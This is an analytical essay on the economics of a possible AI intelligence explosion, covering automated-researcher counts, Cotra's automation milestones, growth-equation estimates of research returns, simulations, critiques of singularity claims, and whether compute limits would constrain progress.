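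Twenty million AI researchers would outnumber 5,000 human ones by about 4,000 to 1. Davidson's 2023 essay *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on Cotra and Piper's blog, put the increase at 100,000-fold. Twenty million is less than 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. An AI workforce of that size could overwhelm the AI researchers but still be tiny next to the whole economy, so it matters a great deal which of the two it has to outcompete.

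### Why the chips could stay the same

These writers' central assumption is that AI can get much more out of the chips the economy has already supplied. None of them denies that AI depends on the economy, but on this assumption its suppliers have to keep working but don't have to speed up.

Defenders of the claim leave the suppliers out of the comparison because better software can increase the number of automated researchers without more chips. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run 40 million researchers instead of 20 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

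The chips also have to last until the explosion is over. They should if it takes a year or two, because chips work for several years. If it took ten, the company would have to replace nearly all of them and would depend on its suppliers again.

A more serious problem is that the researchers need some of the same chips to test their ideas. Without enough computing power for experiments, many of them would be waiting for hardware, as Vinding describes.

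### When many researchers are worth less than one

The estimates treat research as if it could be divided into equal pieces. Chan and colleagues warn that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Whether having more researchers can make up for less skill depends on the task.

Shulman expects early AI systems that do research to rely on many runs of a weak system, with thousands of runs sometimes doing the job of one person. He gives examples of how this can work. Developers can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. They can also have it search through thousands of possible moves, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did, or write a huge number of programming exercises with tests that check the solutions.

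A little arithmetic shows where this stops working:

- **Voting.** If each copy has a 60% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so adding copies makes the result worse. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting even when they are usually right.
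- **Searching.** If each copy has one chance in a thousand of finding a solution and a test can recognise it, 3,000 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. If there is no reliable test, someone has to pick the one good answer out of 3,000.
- **Having the idea at all.** If no copy can think of the right approach, a million attempts will do no better than one.

Writing faster code for a known calculation is close to the second case, because a computer can check the result and time it. Deciding which line of research will still look worthwhile in a year is much harder to test, and a company might need good judgement more than extra attempts.

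Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, whom he describes as behind many of OpenAI's most important advances, rather than 100 million junior engineers, which he expected to arrive earlier. He also lists several advantages that copies would have over people. For example, a company could train one and duplicate it instead of teaching each new employee separately, and every copy could learn from what the others had tried. But his argument then requires AI to match one of the best researchers in the field, which is much harder than matching an average one.

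Working faster also helps more than having more workers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a rough estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. She likens this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, rather than leading a team of ten, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched this speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

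AI companies can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a company can give up *k*³ copies of a model to run one copy *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, it would replace 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast. Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers would become 160,000, each working at 25 times the original speed. Together they would do only a fifth as much work, but they could finish a 25-day chain of steps in one day.

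A workforce 4,000 times as large is unlikely to make progress 4,000 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects only a tenfold acceleration from a million times as much research effort. Eth and Davidson guess that the time software takes to double in efficiency might fall from six months to one or two, a speed-up of three to six times. Phil Trammell argues on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page that difficulties in dividing up the work and combining the results may limit progress even with millions of AI researchers.

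### What it means to outcompete researchers

Counting heads doesn't settle who contributes more, so we need a measure based on progress itself. Shulman looks for the point at which AI contributes about as much to progress as humans do. A new office machine that makes people 0.1% more productive won't start an explosion, he says, but AI that makes researchers 50% or 100% more productive might. He expects AI to reach that point well before it can do everything a researcher can, because companies can use enormous amounts of it for whatever it does well. He thinks an intelligence explosion would already be far advanced by the time AI equaled people in every respect.

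Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, asks what would happen if the people disappeared. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026), Cotra defines three milestones that apply to any industry:

- **Adequacy** is the point when machines can make at least some progress without people.
- **Parity** is the point when removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the point when removing the people would make progress *faster*.

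If *P* is the pace of progress with people and AI together, *H* the pace with people alone and *A* the pace with AI alone, then adequacy means *A* > 0, parity means *A* > *H* and supremacy means *A* > *P*. Cotra had earlier proposed another test, which AI meets if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25% (*A* > 0.75*P*). She calls the threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity.

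In the next table, the combined output of people and AI (or other machines) is always 100. The farming figures follow Cotra's description, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Machines alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | under 10 |
| AI that doubles researchers' output but can't work alone | 0 | 50 |
| AI research adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| AI research parity | 31 | 30 |
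| Cotra's firing test | 76 | 15 |
| AI research supremacy | 101 | 10 |

The losses from removing each side don't have to add up to 100%. Modern farming would lose well over 90% of its output without machines and all of it without people, so the machines are extremely useful but haven't reached even adequacy. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where Cotra says a human partner is just a burden once we care about cost.

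The second row shows why the choice of measure matters. AI that doubles researchers' output adds as much as the people produced alone, so it meets Shulman's criterion. It hasn't reached adequacy by Cotra's test, because nothing would happen without the people. If Shulman is right that large partial contributions are enough, an intelligence explosion might begin before AI outcompetes researchers in the sense of parity. But parity is closer to the ordinary meaning of outcompeting, since it compares what each side would lose without the other.

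Cotra applies her three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which gives six in total. Production covers chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. If the AI-researcher claim is right, parity in research should be enough for an intelligence explosion, whereas the whole-economy claim implies that AI would also need something closer to parity in production.

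In April 2026 Cotra thought research would probably stall within weeks if AI agents worked alone, though she wouldn't have been shocked if they had already reached research adequacy. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. According to the full post on Planned Obsolescence, parity would mean millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, which she thought would bring research supremacy within another year.

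She expects the production milestones to follow. The AI systems that came out of this process could probably learn physical skills, including those used in mining and chip manufacturing, from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots for it to control. This forecast is a version of the AI-researcher claim, because the research milestones help to cause the production ones. If the whole-economy claim were right, research parity wouldn't bring such a sudden acceleration.

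Cotra's dates for research may already be too late. By November she had written that a naive extrapolation from Anthropic's recent progress implied superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which AI meets when a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This test is stricter than parity because few companies employ a team that good. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably meet it in 2027.

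Probably nobody will run either test. A company has no reason to send its researchers home just when AI can barely manage without them, so Cotra expects that nobody will notice when AI reaches adequacy. The result would also depend on how long the test lasted. AI agents might keep going for a week on plans that people had left, then get stuck in the second month when they had to choose a new direction.

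People disagree more about production than about research. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain itself and grow if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about humanoid robots and *tacit knowledge*, the skills people learn by doing a job and can't easily write down. If Lee is right, AI might outcompete every AI researcher and still need people to make its chips.

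## Check whether progress outruns diminishing returns

AI that outcompetes every AI researcher might speed up progress only once. Progress will keep accelerating only if each software improvement adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, even though the next one is harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate when progress speeds up or slows down with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months and progress slows, but if it takes three, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

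### The growth equation

Most recent models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in the whole economy. Ord writes it like this:

*dA/dt* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is the quality of AI software, which we can think of as its efficiency. If *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work.
- *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises.
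- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for one another.
- *β* (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before.

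Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*). If *L* stays the same and *β* is above 0, this rate falls as software improves. Human researchers can keep the rate steady only if their numbers keep growing.

The situation changes once AI does all the research, because better software then supplies more labour. If *C* is the fixed amount of compute that runs the AI researchers, then *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

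*dA/dt* = *δ* · (*C* · *A*)^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*) = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

and the growth rate becomes *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Only *A* changes here, so growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, and the condition is that *r* is above 1.

Some papers use *r* for a number other than *λ*/*β*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both numbers cross 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they usually differ elsewhere. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, for example, *λ*/*β* is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

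The equation *L* = *C* · *A* holds exactly if *A* measures how efficiently a finished model uses compute when it runs. Chan and colleagues note that the available data mostly measure how efficiently developers can *train* a model, and more efficient training leads to more capable systems rather than more of them. With those data, the equation works only if a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which nobody has established.

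### An explosion and a fizzle

Suppose *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when *A*^0.2 reaches 10, at which point software is 100,000 times as efficient. That takes 16.6 doublings. If the first one takes three months, all of them take 3 × (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.87), or about 21 months.

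With the two values reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and progress fades.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 3 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 3 months | 10.4 months |
| Efficiency gain after about 21 months | 100,000-fold | 120-fold | 35-fold |
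| Pace after about 21 months | 10 times as fast | unchanged | half as fast |

Even the fading case brings a 35-fold gain in under two years. Eth and Davidson give a similar example, in which *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software would then improve about 30-fold in the first year, perhaps as fast as AI improves today from software and hardware combined.

The whole-economy claim would be right if *r* were below 1, as it is with the reversed values, because software progress could then settle at a steady rate only if *C* kept growing. With *λ* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.6, software efficiency would eventually double twice for every doubling of compute. AI would do all the research, but the rate of progress would depend on how quickly suppliers provided more chips. If *r* is above 1, software progress can accelerate on existing chips.

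### Estimates of *r*

We can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because the same equation describes human researchers. If software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must exactly make up for the extra difficulty. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson try this for algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so *r* was about 4, though they put little weight on this figure.

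In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. For language models, these were papers filed under both natural language processing and deep learning. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

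The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, all above 1. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so a fizzle would also fit the data there. Earlier Epoch estimates for related fields varied even more, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Papers are a poor measure of research effort, since much of the work at AI companies is training models. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency for language models tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

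Both methods miss research done elsewhere. Language models use a technique that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*. The measure of progress is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had to use a single average rate and assume it was constant, even though reasoning models may have sped up progress.

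Rapid growth in compute over the same years may have pushed all the estimates up. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under a simple assumption about how much experiments depend on compute, holding compute fixed would cut every estimate to a third of its value, putting them all below 1.

Knowing that *r* is above 1 isn't enough to work out how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

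But with *λ* = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic, though they hope the ratio *λ*/*β* is more reliable than either number alone. The estimate that progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast depends on the value of *λ*, which is its least believable part. If we keep *r* at 1.39 but lower *λ* to 0.6, it takes 37 months, and software has to become nearly a million times as efficient by then, rather than about 360 times.

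### Simulating the acceleration and its limit

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research while compute stays fixed. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast. The simulation runs many times with different values for four quantities:

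| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| *p*, the benefit of more researchers working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Software gains left before the limit | 10^6-fold | 10^11-fold | 10^16-fold |

Here *p* replaces *λ*, and it is lower because compute for experiments stays fixed. After each doubling of software, the program multiplies the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) and lowers *r* by a fixed amount. When software reaches its limit, *r* is zero and progress stops.

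The median *r* of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments, several of them guesses:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the extra capability that comes from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run, such as scaffolding | 4 |
| Stop the growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy gains that came from designing for ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
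| Allow for improvements getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. If the second step had left *r* unchanged instead of doubling it, the result would have been well below 1.

The limit is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 calculations and that developers will use 10^28 to train the first AI that can do all AI research. On these figures, software could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

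They expect further gains beyond that, because the brain learns from limited, often irrelevant data and works within biological constraints. Multiplying their guesses for each advantage gives another factor of 10^4 to 10^14, but they lower the top of this range to 10^10 in case they counted some gains twice. Even the low end of their total, a millionfold gain, is far larger than anything on record. Their example from past data is a 100-fold gain in three years for training a system as good as GPT-2.

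The simulation gives these chances of packing several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years. The simulation's historical baseline includes progress from both software and compute, with half attributed to each. Software alone would therefore need six years of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden trust the results to at most one significant figure.

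Much of the acceleration in a typical run comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and *r* falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. An eightfold initial speed-up is enough for three years of progress in one year, even if the pace hardly rises afterwards. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is a better guide to a sustained explosion, because that usually requires high returns and a distant limit.

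The size of the initial jump is uncertain too. A survey of only five AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on the question's wording. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. When they modelled automation as gradual instead of sudden, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They think this is because the gradual version starts with higher returns and a more distant limit.

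### Will high returns last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. They claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also thinks ideas would still get harder to find if AI did the research, because this "fishing-out" comes from the problems themselves, whoever or whatever is working on them.

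He gives several examples. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, so the industry had to greatly increase its effort to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years.

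These examples show that *β* is above 0, which all the models here already assume. The important question is whether it is above *λ*. Thorstad's chip example suggests that returns can be high even as research gets harder. Effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5, similar to the 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson report for computing hardware. The figure would be lower for labour alone, since the industry also spent more on equipment. These high returns didn't cause an explosion in chip technology because better chips didn't replace the engineers.

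Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. For chess and Go, the improvement looks linear partly because players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which Ord points out is a logarithm of a more basic measure. A steady rise in Elo rating therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more AI research a better system could do, which is what we need for the growth equation.

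Thorstad's strongest objection is that an intelligence explosion requires returns to stay high. He criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for arguing from a single case, in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing was better at designing machines than an average person and achieved far more. Even if that case shows high returns early in the history of computing, it doesn't show that they will last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad compares this with world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

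Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. No measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth that eventually becomes vertical, because later changes can always offset earlier ones. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

Diminishing returns matter more the longer the explosion has to last. Thorstad's objection is very damaging to a forecast of godlike machines, which requires high returns over an enormous range. Packing years of progress into months requires them over a smaller range. On Chan and colleagues' figures, *r* would have to stay at its estimated level while software became about 360 times as efficient. But with the lower value of *λ*, it would have to stay there for a gain of nearly a millionfold, and Thorstad's objection is much stronger in that case.

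### How long each round takes

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 23 months. To get close to that point, AI systems would have to build their successors in almost no time.

Ord replaces the continuous process with separate rounds. In each one, AI systems develop an improvement and put it to use, and he calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He proves that growth becomes vertical only if two conditions hold:

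- The times of all the rounds, *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …, add up to a finite number. If the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total has no limit, so growth never becomes vertical.
- The system's ability rises without limit over the rounds. The gains don't have to get larger each time.

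A minimum generation time therefore rules out vertical growth, however much AI improves in each round. If each round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year.

An intelligence explosion doesn't need vertical growth, though. AI could still make three years of progress in one year if each of those four rounds brought nine months' worth at today's pace. Ten years of progress would require two and a half years' worth per round. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even without further acceleration.

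He thinks it's plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over more research and the rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off as software approaches its limit. If so, models with *r* above 1 could describe the acceleration well and still be wrong about what comes next.

Training a new model is the most obvious reason for a minimum generation time. Chan and colleagues consider it the most significant slow step in AI research. AI researchers might avoid some training runs by improving scaffolding or continuing to train an existing model. Ord doubts that the fastest methods would go far alone. For example, an AI system might redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

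Developers could also use part of each software improvement to shorten training. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Progress would accelerate more slowly than if the whole gain went into better models, but training runs would keep getting shorter.

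Davidson and Houlden tested this in a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. They estimate that the pace would double after about six doublings of software instead of five, because one would go toward shortening the training runs. The chance of getting three years of progress in one year barely changed. Under the same rule, progress in the example with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4 would become ten times as fast after about 25 months instead of 21.

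That delay stays small only if training runs keep getting shorter. A 90-day run would have to take nine days for progress to become ten times as fast, and less than one day for it to become a hundred times as fast. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much shorter runs could get. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

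## Check whether computing power limits what more researchers can do

AI researchers need chips for experiments because they can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into training that never directly shaped a released product.

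A much larger workforce might therefore spend most of its time waiting for chips. Suppose a company has a million chips for experiments. Its 5,000 human researchers can use 200 chips each. If 20 million AI researchers replace them, 20 researchers have to share each chip, so each gets 72 minutes a day on one chip. The AI researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them may leave fewer chips for experiments.

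If computing power limits what more researchers can do, progress would still depend on how fast factories deliver chips, even if AI were better at research than every human researcher. That would support the claim that AI has to outcompete the whole economy, or at least the intermediate claim that it has to outcompete the chip industry as well as the researchers.

### A formula for replacing one input with another

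How much the queue matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Researchers with more time might design a test more carefully, for example, or find a smaller one that answers the same question. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which appears in a standard formula for combining two inputs:

*F* = [*γ* · *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*) · *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

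Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute, and *F* is the research output that *K* and *L* produce together. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

Suppose *K* and *L* both equal 1 today and have equal weights, and *L* then rises to 1,000 with no added compute. If *σ* is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, so *F* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If *σ* is 2, the inner exponent is 0.5, so *F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* · *L*, so *F* is about 32.

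| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can't raise output above a ceiling, which also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is 5 if compute and labour have equal weights, 2.6 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and 13 if it has one-third.

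Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers. Their conditions can be written in terms of *r*, the returns to research effort:

- If *σ* is above 1, compute doesn't change the condition, and *r* has to be above 1.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a third of the weight on labour, *r* would have to be above 3.
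- If *σ* is below 1, ideas would have to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Even a hard limit still allows a burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every eight months and AI suddenly makes progress five times as fast, which is the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7. If each doubling then takes 32% longer than the last (*β* = 0.4 in the growth equation), the pace falls back to its old level after about 20 months. By then software is about 56 times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would have taken nearly four years at the old pace. The speed-up would happen only once, and progress would slow from then on.

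### The argument from other industries

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a compute limit would stop a software-driven explosion early. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they look at other industries, where inputs often can't easily replace each other. For example, they cite a study of American manufacturing in which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch's researchers think a value that low would end the explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

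Tom Davidson quotes and replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He finds a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times hard to believe. Unlimited researchers could shrink experiments, abandon failing runs early, and improve every part of the code, and he thinks such changes would help a washing-machine factory much less. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

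This argument rests on intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers. Davidson acknowledges that someone who thinks experiments matter most could accept the lower limit.

His criticism of the manufacturing data is stronger. The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also mostly cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do that in days or weeks. But these points mainly show that we can infer little about AI research from the figure of 0.7, and they don't give us a better figure.

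The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If they are right, better judgement could get a lot more out of the same chips. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and the survey compares typical researchers with good ones, not with AI far more capable than any human.

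Within Davidson's preferred range, the exact elasticity matters little at first. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.83 and by 3.2 at an elasticity of 1. A thousand times the labour multiplies it by 10 and 32 respectively, and 100,000 times the labour by 20 and 316. He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion early on but could well do so later.

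Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year, despite any compute limit. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, because that gain would take 11 years at the rate Epoch estimated for language models, with software efficiency doubling every eight months.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute, a company that spends its research budget as cheaply as possible will follow the equation

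ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. A company with an elasticity of 1 will buy twice as much compute per employee, so it splits its budget as before. With an elasticity of 2 it will buy four times as much, and with 0.5 it will buy only 1.4 times as much and spend a larger share of its budget on staff. Whitfill and Wu can therefore estimate *σ* from how steeply compute per employee rises as wages rise relative to the price of compute.

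During those years compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay useful. The input is now the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments, and vice versa.

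The answer reverses because, although each calculation got cheaper, frontier training runs grew so fast that an experiment of proportional size got more expensive, even relative to wages. In the first version, companies bought more compute as its price fell. In the second, they spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments that were getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

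With equal weights, a thousand times the labour would multiply research output by about 330 if the elasticity were 2.58, but wouldn't increase it if the elasticity were zero.

| Data used | Observations | *σ* for compute | *σ* for frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Everything except 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
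| Compute prices adjusted | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but adjusting compute prices moves the estimate below 1. The adjustment accounts for better software getting more out of each chip, which makes compute effectively cheaper than its rental price. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

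The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. Some of the figures are also rough. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites. They also assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, although a company may buy chips for other reasons, such as expecting more customers.

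The biggest weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into experiments looks very different, perhaps because OpenAI's accounts count many experiments as training. Using the wrong ratio could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

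The fixed ratio especially weakens the estimate for frontier-size experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of these experiments never changes, so the data can't show how companies behave when they can run more or fewer of them. The estimate then depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices. It is a reason to take the compute limit seriously, but it is a weak measurement of that limit.

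### How large an experiment has to be

Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of frontier size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed ratio doesn't remove the limit, because experiments at a thousandth of frontier size need more computing power as frontier runs grow. Researchers can escape the limit only if they keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

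Past progress gives some reason to doubt that more researchers can make up for limited computing power. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the software improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related estimate that training methods have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers who looked only at small models would have seen less than half of the progress, measured in doublings.

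Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient.

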